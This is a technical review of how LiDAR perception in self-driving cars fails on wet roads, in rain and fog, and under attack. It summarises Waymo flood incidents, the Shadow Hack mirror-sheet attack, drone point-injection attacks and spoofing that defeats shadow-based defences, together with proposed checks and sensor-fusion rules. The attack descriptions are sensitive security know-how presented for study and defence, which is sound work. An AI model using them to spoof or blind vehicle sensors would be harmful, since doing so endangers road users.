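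The model also uses whichever polarisation gets more light through the water, which generously assumes that manufacturers have chosen the best one. The 0.5 m margin in step 1 includes tyres, kerbs and low obstacles, so the model, taken literally, would treat them as wet road. Because the model can only dim or delete points, it never produces a mirrored vehicle below the road.

Hahner and colleagues used the model to train seven object detectors and tested them on real snowy recordings. They scored car detection by average precision, which penalises both missed and false detections. In heavy snowfall, adding simulated wet ground to the training data raised every detector's score, but only by 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points. Simulated snowfall alone helped more in all seven cases. Compared with snowfall alone, combining the two improved three detectors and made four worse.

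In clear weather, training with wet ground alone lowered the scores of six of the seven detectors by 0.1 to 1.2 points. The tests show a small benefit in snow but provide little evidence of how well the detectors would work on a wet road under a clear sky.

### Water on the road and water in the air

*All Weather Perception* (Radecki, Campbell and Matzen, 2016) describes a 2014 competition for self-driving cars in South Korea. It rained on the morning of the second day, and two cars that had completed the course the day before crashed. The paper attributes the crashes mainly to perception failures caused by the wet road and humid air. This evidence comes from early vehicles and doesn't separate the effect of the road surface from that of the air.

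Water on the road removes distant road points from the LiDAR scan and can stay for hours after the rain stops. Drops in the air weaken every return, including those from cars and pedestrians, and some scatter enough light back to create false points. Tyre spray has the same effects in a small, moving cloud behind a vehicle, even when no rain is falling.

A rough calculation suggests that water on the road weakens the road's return more than rain in the air does. Rain that limits visibility to 1 km removes about 15% of the light over a round trip to a point 20 m away. By the table above, a smooth film of water removes about 90% of the road's return at that distance. Fog can block much more light than rain. With visibility of 8 m, less than 1% of the light would survive a round trip to a point 5 m away.

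Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, tested a 128-beam LiDAR in an indoor hall with artificial rain and fog. They counted the points on the floor within an area about 20 m long and 4 m wide, averaged over 50 scans:

| Condition | Points on the floor | Change from dry |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | About 14,000 | – |
| Rain | About 8,000 | −43% |
| Fog | About 2,000 | −86% |

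The team attributes the loss in rain to puddles that deflected the beams, and the loss in fog partly to droplets that stopped the beams before they reached the floor. In both conditions, the sensor also recorded points very close to itself, where there were only droplets. The loss measured in rain therefore combines the effects of the puddles and the falling drops. A scan of the wet floor just after the rain stopped would have separated the two effects.

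The loss was probably greater because the sensor stood only 0.75 m above the floor. Its beams reached the water at a shallower angle than those of a roof-mounted unit would. Still water 10 m away reflects 63% of the light from a sensor at that height, compared with 34% from one at 1.8 m.

*Leveraging Adverse Weather for Enhanced LiDAR Spoofing in Autonomous Driving*, by Capraru, Lupu and colleagues, reports that heavy rain on real roads cut the number of ground points by more than 90% beyond 12 m. The example sensor loses a wet road at a similar distance, 14 m, although the sensor and road were different. The paper also cites Hahner and colleagues for the claim that a 0.53 mm water film halves a sensor's maximum range. The main text of that study shows the wet scan but gives no such figure, and the study used a different sensor from the one Capraru and colleagues name.

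None of these tests involved a puddle made to mislead a vehicle. The puddles in the indoor hall were a by-product of the artificial rain, and Yahia and colleagues ran their mirror trials only in clear, dry weather. The nearest equivalent is the mirror sheet that Kobayashi and colleagues laid on a dry road. A puddle should remove fewer points than the sheet at short range, because water reflects much less light than a mirror does at that range.

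### Spoofing attacks in the rain

Wet roads also weaken some defences against active laser spoofing. Capraru and colleagues examined this with a "rain-aware threat model", which sets out what an attacker wants, knows and can do. It covers attackers who add a false object or hide a real one, in rain ranging from light to 30 mm per hour. They assume a rotating sensor and a detector that does not filter out the effects of weather. They mention reflective and specially shaped objects but do not analyse them.

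Rain makes an attack harder by weakening the laser signals and limiting where the attacker can stand. But it also helps the attacker, because many defences depend on LiDAR points that a wet road does not return.

One such defence, CARLO, checks whether an object is solid by calculating the share of points that lie behind it, and rejects the object if the share is too high. A real car blocks the laser, so few points appear behind it, while a phantom lets the beams through to the road beyond. On a wet road, however, there may be no points behind a phantom either. In the team's tests with phantoms at least 10 m away and no more than 20 injected points, the share was usually zero. Genuine objects can have shares of up to about 0.7 or 0.9, so the phantoms easily passed the check.

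Other defences look for the gap, or shadow, that a solid object leaves behind it. ShadowCatcher accepts an object if its shadow looks plausible, and on wet asphalt it accepted phantoms because the missing road points looked like a shadow. A related defence searches for shadows with no visible object in front of them, to find real objects that an attacker has hidden. A few injected points in a wet scene made it report hidden objects that didn't exist. According to Capraru and colleagues, shadow-based defences fail beyond about 10 m, mainly because the road is wet and regardless of how hard it is raining.

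A third group of defences compares successive scans and raises an alarm if an object appears or changes too suddenly. The rain itself disrupts these more. At 13 m, the number of points on a car varied between about 50 and 100 as the rain eased from 40 to 10 mm per hour. The software must either tolerate such changes and miss some phantoms, or raise false alarms about real cars.

Capraru and colleagues also argue that rain lets attackers succeed with fewer injected points, but their simulated benchmark gives this limited support. They tested one detector with two sensors at distances of 10 to 24 m. Up to 20 m, attacks needed 20 points in both clear weather and rain. The number fell only beyond that distance, to as few as 2. With the lower-resolution sensor in heavy rain, attacks at 20 to 24 m succeeded in only 20% of cases by the most lenient measure, and the detector found the real car in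 only 20% of cases when there was no attack. All the percentages are multiples of 20, apparently because each covers only five distances.

The simulated rain may also have been too strong. The study models the loss of light over a distance z with the factor exp(−2αz), where α = 0.01 r^0.6 and r is the rain rate in millimetres per hour. If z is in metres, rain of 30 mm per hour leaves 5% of the light after a round trip to an object 20 m away. That corresponds to visibility of about 50 m, typical of dense fog. The simulator did not include wet roads, so the evidence about road surfaces comes from the team's separate tests of the defences.

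### Robotaxis in standing water

The best-documented recent incidents involve Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle came to an impassable flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, the vehicle detected the potentially impassable water, slowed and drove on. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* describes what is probably the same incident, in which water swept an empty vehicle into a creek in San Antonio.

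Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems. The recall report leaves the cause field blank and doesn't name a sensor, so it provides no evidence that LiDAR was at fault. According to Waymo, the vehicle detected the water but then responded incorrectly. LiDAR could still have contributed if it failed to show how deep the water was, but the report doesn't discuss depth measurement.

Waymo first tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps while it developed a permanent fix, according to NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). These measures keep vehicles away from floods that the company can predict, but do not change how the vehicles perceive water. On 20 May, a month after the restrictions took effect, another empty Waymo vehicle got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta. Waymo told the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026)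 that the flooding had begun before the official flash-flood advisory. It did not answer the newspaper's question about how its vehicles would respond to a burst water main, which no weather forecast would predict.

*Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service* (Tolomia, 2026) reported that month that Waymo was also updating its software for detecting flooded roads. During a storm in San Francisco on 18 November 2026, a Waymo vehicle did the opposite. It stopped in front of water spouting from manhole covers on Oak Street and blocked one of the few lanes that other traffic could still use, according to *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026). *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported that several other robotaxis also caused traffic jams and that Waymo temporarily paused its service in the city.

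A column of water in the air scatters laser light and can appear in the point cloud as a solid obstacle, so LiDAR could have caused the stop on Oak Street. But cameras can also detect spouting water, and the vehicle may have been deliberately programmed to stop for it. The vehicle's behaviour alone isn't enough to determine why it stopped.

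## How object detectors turn missing or extra points into errors

An object detector can mistake a gap in the point cloud for an object, which can cause unnecessary braking. Some detectors report a car where a flat sheet has removed a patch of road from the scan. A few extra points near a real car can also make a detector miss it.

### Searching cells and searching points

Voxel-based detectors divide the scene into cells, or voxels, and search the resulting grid. *PointPillars* (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018) introduced a fast detector of this type whose cells are vertical columns 16 cm square. Its grid for cars covers 70 by 80 m, or about 220,000 columns, and roughly 97% of them contain no points. A small network condenses the points in each occupied column into 64 numbers, while empty columns hold zeros. A larger network then searches the grid much as image software searches a photograph,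 by combining each cell with its neighbours. It can therefore learn to recognise both clusters of points and empty patches surrounded by road points.

PointPillars scores more than 100,000 preset car-sized boxes spread over the grid, including boxes that contain no points. Training raises the score of any box that closely matches a labelled car. If a labelled box contains no points, the network learns to give similar empty spaces a high score.

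Point-based detectors work directly on the LiDAR points. In *PointRCNN* (Shi, Wang and Li, 2018), one network first sorts all points into foreground and background. It then uses each foreground point to propose a box for the object that point might belong to. The software drops any proposal that contains no points, and a second network refines the rest. In training, a point counts as foreground if it lies inside a labelled box, so a labelled car with no points has no effect on the first network.

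Neither type of detector normally receives information about whether the pulses crossed an empty place and hit something beyond it, or never reached it. Hu, Ziglar and colleagues argue in *What You See is What You Get* (2019) that storing a scan as a list of points destroys this distinction. They restored it with a map of free, occupied and unknown cells, much like an occupancy grid. Adding this map to PointPillars improved its accuracy on nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings. *SparseAlign* (2025) instead adds artificial points along the beams to mark free space, which helped slightly. Both results come from ordinary driving data, not from gaps made on purpose.

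### Shadow Hack

Kobayashi and colleagues tested whether a gap in the points, or shadow, like the one behind a car could alone trigger a detection when no car was there. Their attack, Shadow Hack, uses a flat sheet on the road that returns almost no light to the sensor. One such material, a mirror sheet, removed over 96% of the points on all five sensors in their material tests.

They first simulated the attack in AWSIM, a driving simulator for Autoware, and treated the sheet as perfectly invisible to LiDAR. They used a search program to find the shape that produced false cars over the widest range of distances. They then recorded ten frames at every metre from 1 to 30 m and ran three public detectors trained on the KITTI driving recordings. Like PointPillars, SECOND-IoU is voxel-based, but it also divides the scene's height into cells.

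| Detector | Simulated sensor | Distances at which nearly every frame contained a false car |
|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 64 beams | 11–21 m |
| PointPillars | 40 beams | 11–27 m |
| PointPillars | 128 beams | 4–12 m and 21–30 m |
| SECOND-IoU | 64 beams | 8–23 m |
| PointRCNN | 64 beams | None; 0% at every distance |

The attack also worked in four other simulated street scenes, with success rates of about 90% or more at distances of 12–19 m. Moving the sensor 1.5 m to either side barely changed this range. Mounting it 30 cm higher shifted the range to 15–22 m.

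The sensors differ because their beams cross the road in lines, and the spacing of these lines determines how the gap looks in the scan. The 64-beam sensor's lines are about 1.6 m apart at 15 m and 3.2 m apart at 21 m. At these distances, a stretch of road as long as a car contains only one to three lines, and removing them was enough to produce a false car. The 128-beam sensor's lines are much closer together between 14 and 18 m, and the attack failed there.

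Kobayashi and colleagues attribute the failures at 9 m or less to the sensor's blind zone near the vehicle. The blind zone cannot be the whole reason, because SECOND-IoU reported false cars from 8 m with the same simulated sensor.

For the physical test, the team laid a mirror sheet on a road and recorded 50 frames at each of five distances with a stationary 64-beam sensor.

| Distance to the sheet | PointPillars | SECOND-IoU |
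|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 0% | 0% |
| 10 m | 100% | 98% |
| 15 m | 98% | 0% |
| 20 m | 0% | 12% |
| 25 m | 0% | 0% |

The study's text gives 100% for SECOND-IoU at 10 m, but its table and abstract give 98%. The test did not include PointRCNN.

The simulation had predicted near-certain success for PointPillars at 15 and 20 m and for SECOND-IoU at 10, 15 and 20 m, but the prediction held for only two of these five combinations. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute SECOND-IoU's shorter range to real-world noise. The 50 frames at each distance show an unchanging scene from a fixed position, so 98% means that the error was stable at that spot, not that 98% of such sheets would cause it. In a separate scan, water droplets on the sheet restored enough points to disrupt the gap.

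The detectors reported a car whenever their confidence reached only 0.1, the default threshold. The mirror study by Bouferroum and colleagues used 0.35 for its detector. A higher threshold might remove many of the false cars, but the published success rates cover only the default.

In a preliminary version of the study, *WIP* by Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues (2024), the results varied more with the surroundings. With the gap placed separately for each scene, PointPillars reported a false car in every frame on an empty plain. In ten city scenes, it did so in 58% of frames on average, with individual scenes ranging from 4% to 100%.

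PointRCNN again had no false detections. The preliminary paper attributes this to PointRCNN removing the ground before it looks for objects. Shi and colleagues describe no such step, but PointRCNN does classify road points as background, which has much the same effect because a gap contains no foreground points from which to generate a box.

### Labelled cars that contain no points

Kobayashi and colleagues traced the false cars to the labels in KITTI. They counted the LiDAR points inside the box of every labelled car and found none in 332 of 28,242 boxes. Another 2,488 boxes contained one to ten points. The labellers had camera images as well as point clouds and were apparently told to mark every car, even those hidden behind other objects. A detector trained on these labels is therefore given examples in which a patch of missing points is labelled "car".

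In *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report 28,742 labelled cars. This is exactly 500 more than the other figure, 28,242, so one of the two probably contains a wrong digit. They count 2,898 cars with ten points or fewer, which is about 10% of either total.

To test this explanation, Kobayashi and colleagues trained PointPillars on other data. The attack failed against models trained on nuScenes or on a dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft, both of which label only objects that contain LiDAR points. This comparison alone would not show that the labelling rules caused the difference, because the datasets also differ in other ways. For example, nuScenes has seven times as many annotations as KITTI (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, *nuScenes*, 2019).

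The stronger evidence comes from KITTI itself. When the team relabelled it under a rule similar to nuScenes's and retrained the detector, the attack became far less effective. The recordings were the same, so the labels must account for most of the effect. The cars with only a few points may account for some of the rest.

Nobody has shown that Shadow Hack works on a commercial self-driving vehicle. Kobayashi and colleagues note that the Apollo driving platform uses PointPillars, but their results show that the architecture alone does not make a detector vulnerable. The training labels matter more, and a company that trains on its own recordings may or may not label hidden cars. Labelling them is useful because a vehicle should keep track of a car that briefly disappears behind a lorry. A developer can check for the vulnerability by counting the labelled boxes that contain no LiDAR points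 and testing the detector on scans with patches of road removed.

### Checking the box for points

The study's defence, BBValidator, checks each box after the detector has reported it:

1. It raises the bottom of the box slightly, so that road points do not count as part of the object.
2. It counts the LiDAR points that remain inside.
3. It discards the box if the count is below a set minimum.

Kobayashi and colleagues tested the check on 111 frames in which the attack had fooled PointPillars. With suitable settings, it removed every false car. If the box kept its original height, the minimum number of points inside it had to be set to at least 19, because some road points fell inside. Raising the bottom of the box by 5 cm lowered the required minimum to 8.

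The check barely affected PointPillars' average precision for cars on KITTI. The score was 77.29% without the check, which changed it by between −0.0004 and +0.0128 percentage points. A tenth of KITTI's labelled cars have ten points or fewer, and a minimum of 19 points would discard them even if the detector found them. The effect was probably small because the detector seldom finds these cars anyway, or because the benchmark gives them little weight.

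The check could discard correct detections more often for the dark objects in this report. If a sensor's beams are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees vertically, the back of a car 1.6 m wide and 1.5 m high receives about 60 pulses at 40 m. If dark paint or a steep angle removed more than 70% of the returns, the car would have fewer than 19 points and the check would discard a correct detection. Such errors would hardly change an average over thousands of ordinary cars.

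Kobayashi and colleagues also combined PointPillars with a camera-based detector so that the system reports a car if either detector finds one. In a simulated approach to the sheet, the camera detector reported no car in 80 frames, but PointPillars reported one in 33 of them, so the combined system did too. Adding BBValidator reduced that number to zero. In a second simulation, where the vehicle approached a car instead of the sheet, the combined system found the car in all 80 frames with and without BBValidator. Higher minimums occasionally made the LiDAR side miss a real car, but the camera side still found it.

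BBValidator checks only for boxes with too few points. Counting points does not reveal mirror phantoms like those Yahia and colleagues produced in Autoware, because these phantoms consist of points the LiDAR recorded.

The beams' paths provide further evidence against a false car. A beam from a sensor 1.73 m high that reaches the road at 25 m is only 0.7 m above the road at 15 m, so a car 1.5 m tall at that distance would block it. A map of free space like the one Hu and colleagues used would record that beams had passed through the supposed car, but they did not test theirs against such gaps.

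### Extra points that hide a real car

In *Can We Use Arbitrary Objects to Attack LiDAR Perception in Autonomous Driving?* (2021), published four years before Shadow Hack, Zhu, Miao and colleagues studied the opposite change to the point cloud. They asked whether ordinary objects could hide a car from a detector by adding points near it. The objects needed a surface that returned laser light, but no special shape or mirror finish.

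In one study, a program repeatedly added small groups of points around a car in a recorded scan and measured the drop in the detector's confidence. It then searched for the smallest set of positions that brought the confidence below the detection threshold. On 200 KITTI scans, the method hid the car from a detector called PIXOR in up to 93% of cases, using about five positions on average. Position mattered more than the number of points, since adding points where the program had found little effect slightly raised the detector's confidence.

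Extra points affected detection most when they lay around the car's outline. Zhu and colleagues suggest that these points distort the shape the detector uses to recognise a car, especially a distant one that returns few points of its own.

They also tested three other detectors on 100 scans each. The attack hid the car from PointPillars in 74% of cases and from VoxelNet, another voxel-based detector, in 71%. It succeeded most often, in 89% of cases, against F-PointNet, a point-based detector that uses a camera image to select the region to search. Extra points can therefore mislead point-based detectors too, so PointRCNN's perfect score against Shadow Hack shows that they are hard to fool with an empty patch, not that they are safer in general.

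For the physical test, Zhu and colleagues flew two small commercial drones near a car while a second car with a 64-beam sensor approached at about 2 m/s. Each drone added only three to five points to a scan. PIXOR missed the car in 88.5% of 801 scans. The miss rate was 97 to 100% at 25–30 m and about 80% at 5–10 m, where the car returned more points. The study shows correct detections before the drones arrived but gives no miss rate for a full approach without them, so the drones may not have caused all of the misses.

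PIXOR's confidence threshold in these tests was 0.7. A high threshold makes a real car easier to hide, while a low one, such as the 0.1 used in the Shadow Hack tests, makes a false car easier to produce. Scores from different detectors are not directly comparable, but a vehicle has to use the same threshold for both kinds of error.

Zhu and colleagues also tried two defences. Training PIXOR on scans with extra groups of points reduced the attack's success rate to 75%. Adding a penalty for low confidence when points appear around a car's outline reduced it to 34%, although a stronger version of the attack still succeeded 59% of the time. They note that positions found on one street may not work on another.

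Later studies support the basic effect but qualify the claim that any object works, because the object's shape also matters. Cheng and colleagues placed virtual objects on the roofs of cars in KITTI scans and tested five detectors. A plain rounded object reduced PointPillars' average precision by 26% and PointRCNN's by 15%. One object with an optimised shape reduced PointPillars' average precision by 57%, and another reduced PointRCNN's by 38%.

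These figures measure lost precision and probably overstate the share of cars the detectors missed. When Cheng and colleagues scored the boxes only as seen from above, the plain object reduced PointPillars' precision by 7%. In many cases the detector may still have found the car but drawn a box of the wrong height, perhaps because it included the object on the roof. Cheng and colleagues also set the intensity of every point to zero, so their results don't show how dark or bright materials would change the effect.

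In the indoor tests of *LiDAttack* (2024), specially shaped printed objects made a detector misclassify its target, but ordinary objects did not. This limits Zhu and colleagues' claim but doesn't contradict it, because the objects stood beside the target, not at positions a search had chosen for ordinary objects.

*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes a laser spoofing attack that fooled both PointPillars and PointRCNN by injecting extra points. The attack worked because the detectors did not check whether one object should block the view of another.

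In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer detectors on recordings from Waymo. They simulated laser attacks rather than materials, but the two change the point cloud in similar ways. When they removed all points in a 20-degree sector around a car, the detectors missed it in 94 to 100% of cases. When they removed 90% of the points in a 60-degree sector, the miss rate ranged from 50% for the best detector to 77% for the worst. In the hardest test with added points, the detectors reported a false car in 32 to 54% of cases.

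The detectors that were most accurate under ordinary conditions tended to cope better with missing points but worse with added ones. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the cause is a common training method that copies recorded cars into other scenes, often in places where the sensor could not have seen them. Hu and colleagues criticised the same method in 2019, although it raised PointPillars' accuracy on the copied classes by 9.1 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it by ruling out another one and did not retrain the nine detectors without the copied cars.

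### From one frame to the brakes

All these success rates are per frame. A vehicle usually tracks objects over several frames before it brakes, so an error that appears once may have no effect. If a detector produced a false car in 6% of frames at random, the chance of one appearing in three given consecutive frames would be about 2 in 10,000. But a sheet on the road stays in place, so the error repeats while the vehicle is within the critical range.

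How long the false detection lasts depends on the vehicle's speed. In the simulation with the 64-beam sensor, PointPillars detected the false car at distances between 21 and 11 m. A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h covers those 10 m in 0.72 seconds, or about seven scans. With the half-second delay from the earlier braking example, it would brake for only the last 3 m and slow to about 45 km/h before the false car disappeared. If the software waited for two more scans, the vehicle would hardly brake at all. With a real obstacle ahead, the same wait would make the vehicle travel 2.8 m further before braking.

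At 30 km/h, the car would stop just inside the critical range, at a distance where the detector reported the false car in nearly every frame, and it might not drive on. Shadow Hack could therefore be more disruptive in slow traffic than on a fast road, if the planner relies only on the detector. An occupancy grid would show no obstacle, because the false car contains no points.

This calculation assumes that a real detector behaves as it did in the simulation. The physical tests used a stationary sensor and took measurements at 5 m intervals. The preliminary paper states that the effect on a driving system was untested. It suggests that tracking might reduce the false detections, since each gap produces them only at certain distances. The later paper includes no braking measurements either.

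Briefly missing a hidden car is harmless if the tracker is still tracking the car from earlier frames. A series of misses is dangerous if it begins before the first detection or lasts longer than the tracker keeps a track. In Zhu and colleagues' drone test, PIXOR still detected the car in about one scan in five at 5–10 m. That might be enough for a tracker to pick it up, but a fast vehicle could not stop in that distance. The scans also still contained nearly all the hidden car's points, so the vehicle could have used an occupancy grid to stop without the detector.

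Detectors that combine several frames do not necessarily make up for missing points. Zhang and colleagues tested one that used the latest four frames. When they removed points from only the newest frame, the detector missed the car in about 47% of cases. The miss rate was about 90% when all four frames were affected, and it fell to 15% as soon as one clean frame arrived. The detector relied mainly on the newest frame, so it recovered quickly, but the earlier frames gave little protection when the attack began. Each simulated attack lasted up to 3.2 seconds. In 3.2 seconds, a car at 50 km/h travels 44 m, almost twice its stopping distance.

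## What cameras, radar and thermal sensors see instead

Most self-driving vehicles carry cameras, and often radar, as well as LiDAR. Another sensor can compensate for a LiDAR error only if the surface affects that sensor differently and the software then relies on the right one. With a mirror, a camera often cannot do this because it receives the same reflected scene as the LiDAR.

### Four surfaces and four sensors

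A camera records visible light from the sun, street lamps or headlights. Automotive radar sends out radio waves about 4 mm long and works out distances from their echoes. A thermal camera records the long-wave infrared that surfaces give off because of their temperature.

In the table, "measured" means a study tested that kind of surface with that kind of sensor, often indoors or at short range. "Inferred" means the entry follows from physics.

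| Surface | LiDAR | Camera | Radar | Thermal camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbing | Weak or missing returns (measured) | Clear by day, little contrast at night (inferred) | Full range on black plastic (measured) | Contrast depends on temperature, not colour (inferred) |
| Transparent | Mostly the background (measured) | Mostly the background; the pane is hard to outline in low light (measured) | An echo from the pane at short range (measured) | The pane, if warmer or cooler than its surroundings (measured) |
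| Mirrored | Phantoms or false clear road (measured) | The same reflected scene (inferred) | An echo from the mirror (measured); phantoms possible (inferred) | The mirror as a cool panel, nothing at the phantom (measured) |
| Wet road | Missing road points (measured) | Glare and mirror images (inferred) | A weaker road echo at shallow angles (measured) | Reflections of the cold sky at shallow angles (inferred) |

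Sources disagree about how well radar detects glass. *3D Human Pose and Shape Estimation from LiDAR Point Clouds* (2025) warns that glass may be nearly invisible to radar, while *GlassFormer* (Grover, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports strong reflections. In measurements for *On Unified Vehicular Communications and Radar Sensing* (2019), aluminium reflected about a third or more of the power, while glass and hard plastic reflected much less.

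Angle and thickness could explain the disagreement. At radar frequencies, glass has a refractive index of about 2.4 to 2.8, so each face reflects roughly 18 to 23% of a perpendicular wave, compared with 4% of LiDAR light. But the pane is also smooth at radar wavelengths, so most of the reflected energy leaves in the mirror direction. Reflections from the two faces can also reinforce or cancel each other, depending on the pane's thickness.

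Grover and colleagues find glass by comparing radar with a depth camera. The radar measures the distance to the strongest reflector, and the depth camera measures the distance at each pixel. If the camera has no reading at a pixel, or a reading well beyond the radar's, the software marks that pixel as possible glass. A neural network then combines these marks with the colour image to outline the pane.

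Each outline's score is the area it shares with the true outline divided by the total area the two cover. On the main test images, the network scored 0.88 both with and without radar. In low light, radar raised the score from 0.49 to 0.59, but the outlines were still poor. The radar covered only about 13 m and could not tell directions apart within its 40-degree beam.

Car radar measures direction, but its angular resolution is rarely finer than 1 degree, according to *Optically Transparent Meta-Grating Embedded in Rear Windshields for Automotive Radar Detection* (2026). One degree spans about 0.9 m at a distance of 50 m, which makes it hard to tell whether an object is in the lane or just beside it.

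On wet roads, radar might help explain a gap in the LiDAR scan. Viikari, Varpula and Kantanen (2008), in *Automotive Radar Technology for Detecting Road Conditions*, measured worn asphalt in a laboratory. At 77 GHz, water weakened the echo at shallow angles and strengthened it near the perpendicular. At 24 GHz, water changed the ratio between two polarisations by about 4 decibels, a factor of 2.5, which could distinguish a wet patch from the gap behind a hidden object. However, the sample was only damp, and the angles stopped at 80 degrees from the perpendicular, so for a radar half a metre above the road, the measurements cover less than 3 m of the road ahead.

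Weerakoon and colleagues note that thermal cameras can detect glass because it blocks thermal radiation but lets visible light through. *Robotic Perception of Transparent Objects* (2023) describes a set of 5,551 paired colour and thermal images from places such as libraries and shopping malls, in which some glass appears hotter or colder than its surroundings. According to *Enhancing Glass Surface Reconstruction via Depth Prior for Robot Navigation* (2026), thermal, ultrasonic and polarisation sensors add cost and often lack the detail or speed that navigation needs.

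### Mirrors and the limits of cross-checking

Yahia and colleagues used a small thermal camera in their mirror trials. The mirror that hid the traffic cone appeared as a cool rectangle against warmer asphalt. The image showed only the temperature of the ground at the phantom's position.

The first result is more useful because it reveals a solid object. The second is weaker evidence that nothing is there, since a parked car that has cooled to the road's temperature could look much the same. Yahia and colleagues show example images but no detection rates, and note that hot weather can remove the thermal contrast.

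A camera facing a mirror records the same reflected car that LiDAR detects as a phantom. Visible light follows the same mirror geometry, so a stereo camera, which calculates depth from two viewpoints, would also place the car behind the mirror. This contradicts the assumption behind a proposal to identify phantoms by comparing LiDAR with cameras or radar, which is that only LiDAR detects them. *When Depth Lies* (2026) similarly notes that depth maps of reflective scenes can look plausible without matching the real surfaces.

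A mirror that hides a cone from LiDAR also blocks the view of a camera mounted nearby. The camera can help if its software recognises the mirror's edges, or if the camera is far enough from the LiDAR to see around the mirror.

### The 2023 experiment with black tubes

*Assessing the Robustness of LiDAR, Radar and Depth Cameras Against Ill-Reflecting Surfaces* (Lötscher, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) compared a LiDAR, a radar and a depth camera on white and black plastic tubes. The LiDAR was a small model that scans a single plane. The depth camera was a stereo camera that also projected infrared light onto the scene.

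| Sensor | Maximum range, white tubes | Maximum range, black tubes |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR | 10 m | 3 m |
| Radar | 7 m | 7.5 m |
| Depth camera | 6 m | 6 m |

The study reports that LiDAR kept 33% of its range, but its figures work out to 30%. The true loss may be greater, because 10 m was the sensor's rated limit. Under the square-root rule, the black tubes must have returned at most about an eleventh as much laser light as the white ones.

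The study's reflectivity measurements would not have led anyone to expect this. They average 8.7% for white and 2.5% for black, a ratio of only 3.5. The team used a 633 nm red laser, not the LiDAR's near-infrared wavelength, and recorded the reflected beam in one direction.

Despite radar's longer range, adding it to LiDAR produced slower laps than adding a depth camera. Lötscher and colleagues drove a one-tenth-scale racing car for ten laps of an oval track, half of it lined with black tubes. The software used LiDAR data where available and filled the gaps from a second sensor. Average lap times were 7.73 seconds with LiDAR alone, 7.69 with the depth camera added and 8.01 with radar added.

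Radar slowed the car by about 4%, possibly because it often produced false points at short distances. The depth camera's gain was smaller than the typical variation between laps. The study reports a 12% gap between the radar and depth-camera setups, but the gap calculated from the published times is 4%. The depth camera's 6 m range was useful on a small track, but a car at 50 km/h needs 23 m to stop. At 6 m, the camera's average error on the white tubes was already 61 cm.

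*AVD* (2026) reports the reverse failure in tests of a remotely operated wheelchair. Reflective and translucent materials caused glare and blur in the camera images, while LiDAR still recorded clusters of points nearby. The paper compares the sensors using example images and does not measure how often either one detected an obstacle.

### Combining sensors early or late

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors, and the effect of a missing LiDAR return depends on the stage at which the data is combined. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) distinguishes three designs. Early fusion attaches image information to each LiDAR point, so an object with no points gets no image information either. Deep fusion converts each sensor's data into learned features, often on a shared overhead map, and combines those features. Late fusion runs a separate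 detector for each sensor and merges the lists of detected objects.

Late fusion keeps a camera detection even when LiDAR records nothing, but the software must then decide which sensor to follow. Suppose each of two sensors misses 5% of obstacles and reports a nonexistent one on 0.1% of clear stretches of road, and their errors are independent. If the software accepts a report from either sensor, it misses only 0.25% of obstacles but reports a nonexistent one on about 0.2% of clear stretches. Requiring both sensors to report an obstacle cuts false reports to at most 0.0001% of clear stretches but raises the share of missed obstacles to 9.75%.

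| Rule | Obstacles missed | False stops on clear stretches |
|---|---|---|
| Brake if either sensor reports an obstacle | 0.25% | 0.2% |
| Brake only if both do | 9.75% | 0.0001% |

A car that stops when either of two sensors detects an obstacle misses far fewer obstacles than a car with one sensor, but makes twice as many false stops. If one stretch of road in 10,000 contains an obstacle, it makes about 20 false stops for every real one. Requiring both sensors to detect the obstacle almost eliminates false stops, but the car then misses nearly one obstacle in ten.

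Sensor errors are often not independent. If 1% of obstacles are dark objects at night that neither sensor can detect, even the first rule misses at least 1% of obstacles, four times the figure in the table. Adding a third sensor and following the majority helps against independent errors, but when only radar detects a dark obstacle, a majority vote would discard the detection.

A better rule takes into account whether the second sensor should have detected the object. If m is its chance of missing a real obstacle in those conditions and f its chance of a false report, then a missing report changes the odds that an obstacle exists:

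odds after = odds before × m / (1 − f)

Suppose a LiDAR detection makes an obstacle 90% likely, but the camera detects nothing. If the camera misses 5% of such objects by day, the lack of a camera detection lowers the probability to about 31%. If it misses 80% of them at night, the probability only falls to about 88%. Yahia and colleagues warn that a simple check would discard a valid LiDAR detection because the camera could not detect the object in the dark.

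They suggest slowing down until later readings resolve the conflict. By the earlier braking figures, slowing from 50 to 30 km/h cuts the stopping distance from 23 m to 10 m. The example LiDAR first detects a surface of 0.5% reflectivity at 22 m, so a car travelling at 30 km/h could stop for it. Gentle slowing also gives a following driver more time to react than a sudden stop, though a car that slowed for every conflict would still disrupt traffic.

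### Black cars in the rain

*Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* includes a scan from a commercial self-driving system of two cars side by side in the rain. The white car has a normal number of points and the black one almost none. This single example led to a broader test on nuScenes recordings, in which the researchers gave each object a 50% chance of losing all its LiDAR points and left the camera images unchanged. In a separate test, they removed the whole point cloud.

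| Detector | Sensors | Normal score | Objects without points | No LiDAR data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | LiDAR | 56.8 | 28.4 | 0 |
| PointAugmenting | Both | 46.9 | 21.3 | 0 |
| MVX-Net | Both | 61.0 | 34.0 | 0 |
| TransFusion | Both | 66.9 | 34.6 | 0 |
| DETR3D | Cameras | 34.9 | Unaffected | Unaffected |

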